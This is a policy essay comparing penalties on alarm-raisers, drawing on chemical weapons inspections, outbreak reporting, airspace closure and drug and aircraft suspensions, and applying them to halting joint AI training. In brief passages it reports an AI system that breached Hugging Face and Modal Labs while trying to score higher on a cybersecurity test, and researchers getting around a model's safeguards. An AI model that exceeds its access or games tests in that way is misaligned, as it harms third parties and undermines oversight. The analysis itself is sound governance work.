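The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and had 193 member states when *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) reviewed its inspection system. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the treaty, and its inspectors routinely visit sites that members have declared. A state with a secret weapons plant would not declare it, so each member may also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory.

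The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* contains the main rules. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, adds the detailed timetable, along with the views of 28 experts from eight countries who talked through an imaginary inspection. The procedure has six steps:

1. The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The request names the state to be inspected, describes the site and explains the concern.
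2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete, and the staff start preparing.
3. The Council has 12 hours to block the inspection as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Blocking it takes three-quarters of all members, and neither of the two states involved may vote.
4. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
5. The two sides negotiate the boundary of the site and how much the inspectors may see. The host must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival, and they then have up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to more.
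6. The inspectors report to all members. The Council reviews whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right.

The requesting state doesn't need anyone's approval. The inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 of the 41 Council members object within half a day, so a member that stays away in effect supports it. Tucker's experts thought the Council was extremely unlikely to block an inspection. The treaty also sets no standard of evidence, since a "concern" about compliance is enough.

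Only governments can start an OPCW investigation. In a 2025 speech to the Council, the Director-General reminded members that the organization's own staff cannot open one, however credible the allegation (OPCW (2025)). An inspector who becomes suspicious therefore depends on a government to act.

By July 2025, no government had requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's 28 years, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No one had used the treaty's separate procedure for investigating an alleged chemical attack either. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom raised a concern about Russia through a milder option, a formal request for clarification. Russia replied eight days later, within the ten days allowed, and France wrote to the Council again in May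 (OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026)).

Governments have had occasion to request inspections. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay. Investigators appointed by the UN Security Council later blamed Syrian government forces for some of the chemical attacks in Syria. At least some of these cases resemble missed stops in a workplace, although an inspection only establishes facts and would not itself have halted anything.

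### The charge for an abusive request

One possible explanation is that states fear a penalty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the Council finds that a state abused its right to request an inspection, the Council must consider making that state pay some or all of the cost.

This is a very mild threat. It applies only to abuse, so a state that makes a sincere request owes nothing if the inspection finds nothing. According to Tucker, a finding of abuse would need a two-thirds majority, and even then the Council only has to consider charging the state. The charge could not exceed the cost of the inspection. The workshop's hypothetical case involved 30 inspectors at a large chemical complex for three and a half days, which any government that runs spy satellites could easily afford.

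The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) has much tougher provisions. A state that suspects a secret nuclear test can request an inspection, but the treaty organization's Executive Council has to approve it.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Council vote** | Inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of members vote against it within 12 hours | Inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members vote for it within 96 hours |
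| **Effect of an absent member** | Helps the requesting state | Helps the state under suspicion |
| **What can lead to a sanction** | The Council finds that the state abused its right | The Council rejects or ends the inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive |
| **Possible sanctions** | Some or all of the cost of the inspection | The cost of preparations, a temporary loss of the right to request inspections, or a temporary loss of the right to sit on the Council |
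| **In force** | Since 1997 | No |

The voting rules probably matter more than the sanctions. If 30 members of the chemical weapons council oppose an inspection and the other 11 say nothing, the inspection goes ahead. Under the test ban, an inspection would not happen even if 29 members supported it and nobody opposed it. A state with a good case but few allies is much better off under the chemical weapons rule.

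Suspending a state's right to request inspections stops repeated abuse, which a modest charge might not. But a state that made one cynical request may have a real reason for alarm a year later and be unable to request an inspection. Other members could make the request instead, if the suspended state is willing to share its intelligence and they are willing to believe it. A factory that disconnected the andon cord of a worker who had misused it would run a similar risk, because it would have to rely on someone else to notice problems at that part of the line.

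Nobody knows whether the test ban's sanctions would deter honest requests. The treaty cannot take effect until all 44 listed states ratify it, and several have not, so no state has had to decide whether to risk sanctions by making a request.

Syria provides something close to a test for chemical weapons. After a sarin attack killed people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus in 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of military strikes. The Executive Council then adopted special rules for Syria, including an "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites" (OPCW). Any member could name a suspicious site, and inspectors were to go there as soon as possible.

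UNIDIR's *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the Council had no way to stop such an inspection. The Director-General could reject a site as unwarranted, which The Trench's *Draft decision of the OPCW Executive Council on Syrian CW destruction* welcomed as a way to spare inspectors pointless trips. But the state that named the site faced no penalty if it was rejected, and the provision as UNIDIR quotes it includes no charge for abuse. No member ever used this route either.

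If the abuse clause had been the main obstacle, some state should have tried a route without one. This test is imperfect because it covers only Syria, whose fragile cooperation many governments wanted to protect. Still, it is the best available evidence that the clause does little to explain why states hold back.

### Better explanations for the silence

The politics of accusing another state are more likely to deter requests. Tucker says many governments would take a request made without prior private talks as a "slap in the face", but such talks give the suspected state time to remove any evidence. In 2002 John Bolton, then a senior US arms control official, complained that some members treated challenge inspections as tantamount to an abuse of political power. If that view is common, fear of being accused of abuse may deter states more than any bill.

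States also worry about retaliation, since a government that sends inspectors into a rival's chemical plants may soon have inspectors at its own military laboratories. British officials who ran trial inspections at their own sites concluded that even the most sensitive buildings could allow some form of access if the hosts prepared carefully. Their experience suggests the fear is exaggerated, at least for a well-organized state with nothing to hide.

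Another difficulty is that a state may know about a hidden plant from an informant or an intercepted call, and whatever it tells the Council is likely to leak. The experts therefore expected governments to rely on press reports and other public information where they could. A state whose only good evidence is secret might reasonably keep quiet, even if it is nearly certain the plant exists.

The accuser also risks an inspection that finds nothing. The experts thought a guilty state would almost certainly refuse to let inspectors into a room full of chemical shells, because refusing has less serious political consequences than being caught. The most an inspection could realistically find was a "whiff of cordite". An inconclusive report would embarrass the accuser and might seem to clear the accused.

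Disuse makes this worse. By 2002, after only five years, people already expected that the first challenge inspection would have to expose a clear violation. Bertha argues that these expectations, and the likely political and media attention, grow with every year without an inspection. Tucker's experts would have liked one or two inspections a year so that a request was no longer "such a big deal", and they discussed whether a state should request one just to restore the mechanism's credibility. Toyota's workers pull the cord so often that a single pull draws little attention. A state that requested the first challenge inspection now would draw a great deal, which gives each state a reason to let another go first.

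Finally, states have found easier alternatives. The OPCW has run special missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom. After the poisoning of former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the nerve agent. British officials hinted that Russia had an undeclared weapons program but, UNIDIR notes, never formally pursued this at the OPCW. After the poisoning of Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, Britain and 44 mostly Western countries used the treaty's consultation procedure (Meier and Kelle (2021)).

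The alternatives also have weaknesses. The fact-finding mission in Syria depended on the consent of the government under suspicion, and members never negotiated its terms of reference. That made it easy for Syria and Russia to attack its methods when they disliked its conclusions. The rules for challenge inspections, by contrast, took years to negotiate and bind everyone in advance. Governments that chose the less provocative route often got an answer, but it was easier to dispute.

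States were not always so cautious. On April 7, 2018, an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites. Greengarden (2020) argues for requesting an inspection in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. These governments were willing to launch missiles, so the fear that they might have to pay for the inspectors' flights was not what kept them from making a request. They may have doubted that an inspection would change anything, the same sense of futility that kept the water crews from stopping jobs over impossible checklist items.

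The abuse clause is therefore weak evidence about what a serious penalty would do. It shows that a right can go unused for almost three decades, even with hardly any formal penalty, if using it means publicly accusing a powerful neighbor and probably failing to prove the case.

### Reporting an outbreak

A state that raises the alarm about a disease outbreak is reporting on itself, and the penalty can be large even though no rule imposes it. The International Health Regulations require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. Other governments often respond by banning travelers or goods from the reporting country.

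In November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified a heavily mutated coronavirus variant, which South Africa reported to the WHO on November 24. By the time the WHO named the variant Omicron two days later, Britain had already begun to restrict flights from southern Africa. The European Union, the United States and many others soon did the same. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the restrictions in effect punished the country for its skill at genetic sequencing.

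The complaint was a fair description of the incentives. Dutch health officials soon found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's report, so the bans depended on which country had recognized the variant and not only on where it was present. Britain lifted its restrictions on the region in mid-December and the United States did so at the end of the month, by which time the variant was spreading widely in both countries.

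A travel ban differs from the penalty in the chemical weapons treaty, which falls only on abusers, because it does the most harm when the alarm is true. In the threshold model, it is a penalty for justified stops, and more accurate reviewers would not remove it. It also gives governments a reason not to look for new variants, since a country that doesn't sequence has nothing to report.

South Africa quickly reported the discovery anyway. One reason may be that it was made by a network of scientists who routinely shared data internationally, so the government could not have hidden it for long. A single prompt report can't show how many others come late. In *Concealing Disease* (2019), a statistical study of how promptly countries report outbreaks, the political scientist Catherine Worsnop links delays to the prospect of trade and travel barriers. Such evidence is suggestive at best, because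 a slow report can also mean that doctors were slow to recognize the disease, and the countries with the weakest laboratories often have the most to lose from a ban.

The penalty is hard to abolish because the governments that impose bans usually want to protect their own people rather than punish anyone. The regulations already required states to justify measures that significantly interfere with travel or trade, but many states ignored this during the pandemic, and the WHO has no power to fine them.

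In June 2024, WHO members amended the regulations, and the changes took effect for most members in September 2025. The amendments created a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency", a committee to help states carry out the rules, and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for surveillance and response. The money could make outbreaks easier to detect. But the amendments don't penalize unjustified bans or guarantee compensation to countries subjected to them, so a health minister deciding whether to report a new variant today faces much the same risk as South Africa's did in 2021.

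### Closing the sky over a war

A state that closes its airspace comes closer to pulling an andon cord, because flights stop. It also loses the fees that airlines pay to cross its territory.

On July 17, 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. The Ukrainian government was fighting Russian-backed separatists there, and military aircraft had been shot down in the preceding weeks. In response, Ukraine had closed the area to civil aircraft below 32,000 feet three days before the disaster, but MH17 was flying at 33,000 feet.

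The Dutch Safety Board, which led the investigation into the crash of Flight MH17, concluded in 2015 that Ukraine had enough reason to close the airspace completely. Ukrainian officials had said that a military transport plane shot down on July 14, 2014 was probably hit by a weapon more powerful than those the separatists were known to have. The Board also looked at other conflicts and found that states at war rarely close their airspace on their own initiative. One possible reason is that they would lose overflight fees. A government may also be reluctant to admit it no longer controls part of its territory, or may not know which weapons the other side has.

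Ukraine closed only the lower airspace, which preserved the fees from high-altitude traffic. Those fees could explain the decision, but so could a sincere belief that the separatists' missiles could not reach that high, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right. The Board's report is stronger evidence that Ukraine failed to make a justified closure than that money was the reason.

Airlines could also have chosen other routes, and other governments could have forbidden their national carriers to enter the airspace. Yet 61 airlines from 32 countries used the area in the days before the crash, and about 160 commercial flights crossed it on the day of the crash before Ukraine closed it. Many airlines assumed that open airspace was safe. They relied on Ukraine, which had the best information but also the most to lose from closing the airspace.

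In January 2020 Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq and kept its own airspace open while it waited for a possible counterattack. Hours later its air defenses shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran risked no formal penalty for closing its airspace, but closing it for a night would have meant lost fees and canceled flights. It might also have warned the United States that something was coming, or looked like panic.

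### Grounding the 737 MAX

In the cases so far, states mostly raised too few alarms. If states raise too many when they face no penalty, this should show up in cases where governments can stop something quickly and on their own authority while the public is worried.

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff, killing 157 people. Another had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service. China grounded its fleet on March 11, and Singapore, Britain and the European Union's aviation regulator followed on March 12. That evening the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, said its review showed no basis for grounding it. The FAA grounded it on March 13, hours after Canada did.

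Nobody had yet established the cause of the second crash, and most of the regulators had no evidence of their own. Some were presumably copying others. China was also in a trade dispute with the United States, which may have given it a motive to hurt an American manufacturer. But Canada cited satellite tracking that showed similarities between the two flights, and the FAA later relied on similar data and on evidence from the crash site.

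Investigators traced both accidents to flight-control software that pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The FAA kept the aircraft grounded until November 2020, while Boeing redesigned the system. The groundings were therefore justified, including those ordered by regulators that knew very little. They were also sensible at the time, because two similar crashes of a new model within five months made a shared defect far more likely than usual, and another crash could have killed well over a hundred people.

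If governments had faced a fine for a mistaken grounding, the small regulators would probably have waited for the FAA, which had the most information and also the most reason to defend its earlier approval. The lack of a penalty let regulators with doubts act first. It also encouraged others to copy them, though in this case the decision they copied was right.

### Suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine

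Two years later, European governments copied one another again, with a worse result. Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine on March 11, 2021, after reports of blood clots, and Norway and Iceland followed the same day. Ireland and the Netherlands paused it on March 14. Germany, France, Italy and Spain paused it within hours of one another on March 15, although the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was still advising that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks.

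Nicola Magrini, who headed Italy's medicines agency, told the newspaper *La Repubblica* that Italy's decision to suspend the vaccine was political, and that Italy did so because several other countries, including Germany and France, had already suspended it. This is unusually direct evidence of copying. A health minister who keeps using a vaccine after all the neighboring countries have stopped looks reckless if a young patient then dies of a clot, while few people will blame a pause if an elderly person dies of COVID-19 a month later.

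On March 18 the EMA repeated that the benefits outweighed the risks, though it could not rule out a link to some very rare clots. Most large countries resumed vaccination within days. On April 7 the agency said these clots should be listed as a very rare side effect. Many governments then restricted the vaccine to older people, who were at greater risk from the virus, and Denmark abandoned it.

The suspensions are difficult to classify. The hazard was real, so they were not false stops, but for most adults during a wave of infections it was much smaller than the danger of going unvaccinated. Davide Faranda and colleagues modeled the pauses in France and Italy in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2* (2021) and estimated that the lost vaccinations would cause far more deaths than the clots would have, even on pessimistic assumptions about the side effect. Their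 calculations were deliberately rough, and the result depends on how quickly clinics caught up afterwards.

The pauses may also have damaged trust. In YouGov polls that month, majorities in France, Germany and Spain considered the vaccine unsafe, and more people thought so than before the suspensions. Some of that damage would have come anyway once the EMA confirmed the side effect. A government that had kept using the vaccine and later had to admit the link might have lost even more trust, though this can't be tested.

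The broad suspensions probably were overuse by the definition used for workplaces, because they seem to have done more harm than good. Denmark's suspension is easier to defend than those that followed. Denmark had few infections at the time and other vaccines on the way, so a pause did less harm there, and it acted when the signal was new. Italy was in the middle of a severe wave, and its suspension added little information.

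A fine for mistaken suspensions would not have distinguished very well between these cases. The first country to stop takes the greatest risk of being wrong and provides the most useful warning, while later ones can cite the countries that have already stopped. A penalty large enough to discourage Italy from following might have kept Denmark from going first. The EMA's review, which finished three days after the large countries stopped, ended most of the suspensions.

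## Whether penalties would deter justified halts of AI training

A government that paused the AstraZeneca vaccine stopped only its own clinics. In a joint AI lab, a state with a halt right could stop everyone's work, so its partners would have more reason to want a penalty. Published plans describe the kinds of halt people have in mind. A few halts and delays at AI companies in 2026 show what losses a halt might cause and how hard it can be to judge.

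### Who could halt training under published plans

Most plans give the power to halt to a group of states rather than to any single state. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposed an off-switch that the United States, Britain, China and other countries would share, for emergencies such as rogue AI systems. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "Off Switch" more broadly to mean all the technology, laws and institutions the world would need to stop AI development on demand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global "pause button" that would block training runs above agreed limits. In *The Closing Window* (2026), major governments likewise decide on restraint together.

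The draft treaty mentioned earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would begin with a council of the United States and China. A technical body would approve and monitor medium-sized training runs, and could pause a run until it considered it safe. The treaty would ban larger runs.

Some technical proposals come closer to giving a single state the right to halt AI development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a scenario where states hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips that follow rules approved by several parties. If every party must approve, each has a veto over the whole industry. The paper suggests this might be desirable because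 AI development affects all of humanity. The alternative is to require only some of the approvals and let a state that dislikes the new rules fall back on a stricter basic set. But according to the paper, major states would probably reject any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why partners might fear a right to halt training. Sharing control of a "start switch" could restrain a reckless developer, but it could also "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto.

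The proposed halts last anywhere from a few days to decades. In Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, any employee worried about an imminent and extreme risk can trigger a first halt, and longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people. To restart, the technical teams must convince a board that training would not pose an intolerable risk. According to the draft treaty, its ban might have to last for decades.

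Long halts may be hard to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so as the pause goes on, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner and its rival has less time to respond. In the paper's main example, a voluntary pause can last about 19 months before the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months. The inputs are illustrative, but the results suggest that an open-ended right to halt would strain a partnership more than a right with a time limit.

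None of these plans includes a penalty for halting among its main provisions. The draft treaty's sanctions are for developing AI in breach of the rules. When a group decides to halt, nobody in particular can be punished. Existing law offers little guidance. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of forty legal instruments, lists no power to halt in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a 2026 commitment on the responsibilities of frontier developers.

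### How a state differs from a worker

The last two columns of the table compare each risk with the same risk on a factory floor.

| | Factory worker | State in a joint lab | Chilling effect | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power to resist retaliation** | Can lose a livelihood, but may be able to appeal to a regulator | Can absorb a fine, but may have nobody to appeal to | Less likely for large states, more likely for dependent ones | More likely |
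| **Private gain from delay** | Usually none | Time for a national AI program, or bargaining leverage | Little difference | Much more likely |
| **Share of the averted harm** | High for an injury, low for a defect | Harm to its own people, while other countries bear the rest | More likely if the state ignores harm abroad | Little difference |
| **Cost of a stop to others** | Usually minutes of production | Possibly weeks of idle data centers | More likely, because partners have more reason to retaliate | More likely, because partners would give more to end the halt |
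| **Time needed to check the facts** | Often seconds or minutes | Weeks, months or never | More likely | More likely |
| **Number of repeat decisions** | Several per shift | Perhaps a few in the life of the lab | More likely | Could go either way |

Differences in power between the members make it hard to set a penalty. A fine large enough to stop a great power from bluffing could deter a small member that depends on its partners for chips from calling a justified halt. The partners could also retaliate outside the lab, for example in a trade dispute, and no rule about training runs would prevent that.

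The gain from delay varies just as much. In Gan's model, a country six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up if the leader halts, because about four-fifths of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. A country equally far behind but with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. A six-week halt is about an eighth of the first country's catch-up time and nearly a third of the second's. A member with a strong program therefore has much more to gain from a pretextual halt than a member with none.

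A member's willingness to halt depends on how much of the averted harm it would have borne itself. Suppose five equal member countries run a lab. Each loses 10 from a halt, or 50 in total, and a disaster would do harm of 1,000. If the members bear all of that harm equally, each loses 200 and should halt when the chance of disaster exceeds 5 percent, which is also the right threshold for the group. If four-fifths of the harm falls on other countries, each member loses only 40, and a selfish member would wait until the chance exceeded 25 percent, even with no penalty. This matters less if the disaster is human extinction, since every country would lose everything.

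How much a halt harms others depends partly on engineering. Cutting the power to a whole data center would also interrupt unrelated work there, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping important non-AI computing elsewhere. A right to halt only the chips used for training would give partners less reason to resent a mistaken halt and give a state with a bad motive less leverage.

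States would also get little practice at halting. Workers pull the andon cord routinely, but the first halt of a joint training run would make headlines, as would the first challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. The fear of losing partners' trust would also do less to discourage bluffing if the next few months could decide who builds the most powerful AI. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a similar argument about the AI company Anthropic, saying that faking a pause would lose trust for very little gain unless superintelligence was only months away.

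### The cost of a six-week delay

A formal penalty would add to the reasons that states and companies already have for not halting. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, warned of "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve its models' security and alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading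 US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Much of the gap between six weeks and three days is probably because Anthropic's other research continued.

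If the model is roughly right, a halt confined to one training run may set a lab's partners back less than they fear, and a state that called one on a pretext would also gain less. Both points weaken the case for a penalty. A six-week halt may be long enough to fix a specific security problem, but the resulting delay of a few days gives the rest of society almost no extra time to prepare. The estimate is for one company among several, and a joint lab that trained most of the world's frontier models could lose much more time from a halt.

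Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. But the announcement included other news, and the shares had dipped below their original offering price the week before, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

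Outsiders also had difficulty judging why Anthropic had waited. One LessWrong commenter asked whether the company might have finished pretraining some models and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on such a deception. When Anthropic made temporary changes to its pace earlier in the year, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Partners in a joint lab could check that the chips had stopped, but they would still have to guess why.

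A pause is easier to understand when it follows an incident. OpenAI paused its own model training in 2026 after an AI system, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, breached Hugging Face and Modal Labs (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Few people would have called that pause a pretext. But if states felt able to use a right to halt training only after such an incident, they could not use it against hazards that have not yet caused harm, where it is most needed.

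### Nineteen days without two models

The US government ordered a more disputed halt in June 2026. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

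The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested the method and found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tested could do this too. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also makes the model refuse harmless requests more often.

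Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but other critics also doubted the order. Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, points out that the order left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 available although the model had broadly similar abilities. Cody thinks the order did little for security and gave OpenAI an advantage. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, suspected that parts of the administration wanted to take Anthropic down.

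The government cited national security. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the model (Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The two sides already had a bad relationship. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses, and Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

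A tribunal would struggle to classify this halt. The safeguards had a real gap, which suggests the halt was justified. If weaker models could do the same things, the halt prevented little harm and looks false. If officials mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic, the halt was pretextual, although they could have both disliked the company and sincerely feared the model. A penalty based on motive would require judges to resolve these questions, probably with only partial access to government records.

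They would also need a standard, and Anthropic noted that governments have no agreed one for when a bypass is serious enough to act on. Ten days before the export controls, a presidential order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, according to the Center for American Progress. In October the administration still had not published its framework for reviewing AI models, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article in Lawfare. Fines under such unclear rules would discourage honest halts too.

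Anthropic and the government took 19 days to settle their dispute over the June order, even though it concerned finished models that both could test. A dispute over a half-trained model could take much longer.

### Four designs in one example

The table uses the five-member lab to show how different rules would change a member's decision. It assumes that the members bear all the harm of a disaster, and that real hazards are as common and the evidence as good as in the earlier crane example. The last column is for a state that would gain 30 and lose 10 from a halt of normal length, for a profit of 20.

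| | An honest state acts when the chance exceeds | Real hazards acted on, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Profit from a pretext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty and no fast review | 5% | 57 | about 340 halts | 20 |
| No penalty, fast review | 1.3% | 81 | about 1,280 short halts | 5 |
| Penalty of 100 for proven bad faith | 5.5% | 55 | about 300 halts | −10 |
| Charge of 40 for every unfounded halt | 21% | 26 | about 40 halts | −20 |
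| Graded call | 0.3% | 95 | about 3,700 calls | −0.5 |

Here, fast review ends a groundless halt in a quarter of the usual time. Reviewers prove bad faith in 30 percent of pretextual halts but wrongly find it in 1 percent of honest but mistaken ones. The automatic charge covers the other four members' losses. The caller loses 0.5 by making a graded call, which always reveals in time whether the hazard is real. These numbers are invented, and some are generous, so the order of the rows matters more than the exact values.

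### No penalty, with fast review

Under this design, the member that halts owes nothing, and independent reviewers start work at once. Honest states halt more readily because they lose less if they are wrong. In the example, false halts nearly quadruple, but each is a quarter as long, so the lab loses about as much to them as before. Members also act on 24 more real hazards.

A state would still benefit slightly from a pretextual halt. The political damage from accusing its partners might outweigh that benefit, as the long absence of requests for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests. The lab could also require a state that halts the joint run to suspend comparable training at home. An honest state should accept this, since the same hazard could arise in its own program, while a state trying to gain time would lose most of the benefit. But inspectors would need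 access to national AI programs to verify the suspension, and many governments would resist that.

The weak point of this design is its promise of a quick review. A Swedish inspector can usually visit a workplace by the next day, but Lifland thinks disputed judgments about blocking AI training are hard to avoid because the science of risk assessment is so immature. If review takes six months, the design amounts to a veto without penalty.

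Reviewers could avoid much of the delay by deciding only whether the evidence justifies another week, without having to prove the model safe or dangerous. A first halt could end automatically unless they extended it, and each further extension could need wider support, much as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for longer pauses. Some justified halts would end too early under this rule, and that loss has to be weighed against the halts that would never happen if partners refused to grant the right to halt training.

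### A penalty only for proven bad faith

If reviewers rarely mistake honest doubt for deceit, this penalty prevents few justified halts. It also prevents few false alarms, because it isn't aimed at them. In the example, it makes pretexts unprofitable only because reviewers can prove deceit in three in ten of them.

The June dispute makes that look optimistic. Officials gave a security reason, critics alleged a political one, and the models came back without anyone settling the question. If reviewers could prove only one pretext in ten, the expected penalty would fall to 10 and states would again gain by halting on a pretext. Lowering the standard of proof would catch more pretexts but also discourage honest states from halting. If reviewers wrongly found bad faith in 10 percent of honest false halts, members would act on 43 real hazards instead of 55.

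Defenders of this design can reply that a penalty can be useful even if it is rarely used. Some pretexts leave evidence, such as a leaked instruction, or a national program that speeds up just as its government halts the joint run. The lab could also require a state to record its technical evidence when it halts, which would make it harder for the state to invent a better reason later.

### An automatic charge for every unfounded halt

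This design is the simplest because nobody has to judge motives. It also makes a state take into account the losses it imposes on its partners. In the example, it eliminates almost nine in ten false halts and leaves a state that uses the pretext worse off.

But the charge also falls on honest mistakes, which make up most halts at low odds. With the charge, members act on 26 real hazards instead of 57. The lab saves about 15,000 by avoiding false halts but loses about 29,000 from the extra disasters. To make up the difference, the charge would have to prevent roughly 300 pretextual halts, which is almost the total number of false halts that occur without it.

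The charge may also fail to deter the states that worry partners most. A member that stood to gain 60 from a delay would still come out 10 ahead after paying. Somebody would also have to decide what "unfounded" means, so the charge would not be automatic. If the lab repairs a model during the halt and the model then causes no harm, the repair may have prevented a disaster or been unnecessary.

The best argument for the charge is that suspicious partners might otherwise grant no right to halt, and acting on 26 hazards is much better than acting on none. That would be a reason to accept the charge, but only after the partners had rejected a time limit, fast review and a penalty for bad faith.

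### A graded call that becomes a full halt

Here a member first calls for a check while training continues. If the reviewers cannot resolve the concern by a deadline, the run stops, just as Toyota's line stops at the fixed position unless a team leader cancels the pull. A call has so little downside that honest states can raise even faint suspicions. In the example, they act on 95 of 100 real hazards, and none of the false alarms stops training. A state that makes a call on a pretext gains nothing if the reviewers resolve the concern before the deadline.

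Under the stopping default, delay stops the run, so a state that wants training to continue has a strong reason to hand over test results quickly. A state that wants a halt has a reason to delay and may keep raising new questions, so the independent reviewers, not the state that made the call, would have to decide when the concern is resolved.

A check takes time, though, and some hazards require a faster response. If an AI system is already breaking into other companies' computers, a lab should not spend three days discussing whether to stop it. The lab would still need a way to stop the system immediately in emergencies like this, with no penalty for an honest mistake. For less urgent concerns, it could cut the model off from the internet and outside systems during the check.

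Frequent calls could also make reviewers less attentive. In the example, members call on more than a third of all occasions, and reviewers who find nothing 97 times out of 100 may start to check less carefully, much as hospital staff start to ignore alarms. Toyota can handle constant calls because each takes a team leader only seconds, whereas each of the lab's checks could take experts days. The lab would need enough reviewers for the calls it invites, and would probably have to let them screen out trivial calls without treating the members that raised them as a nuisance.
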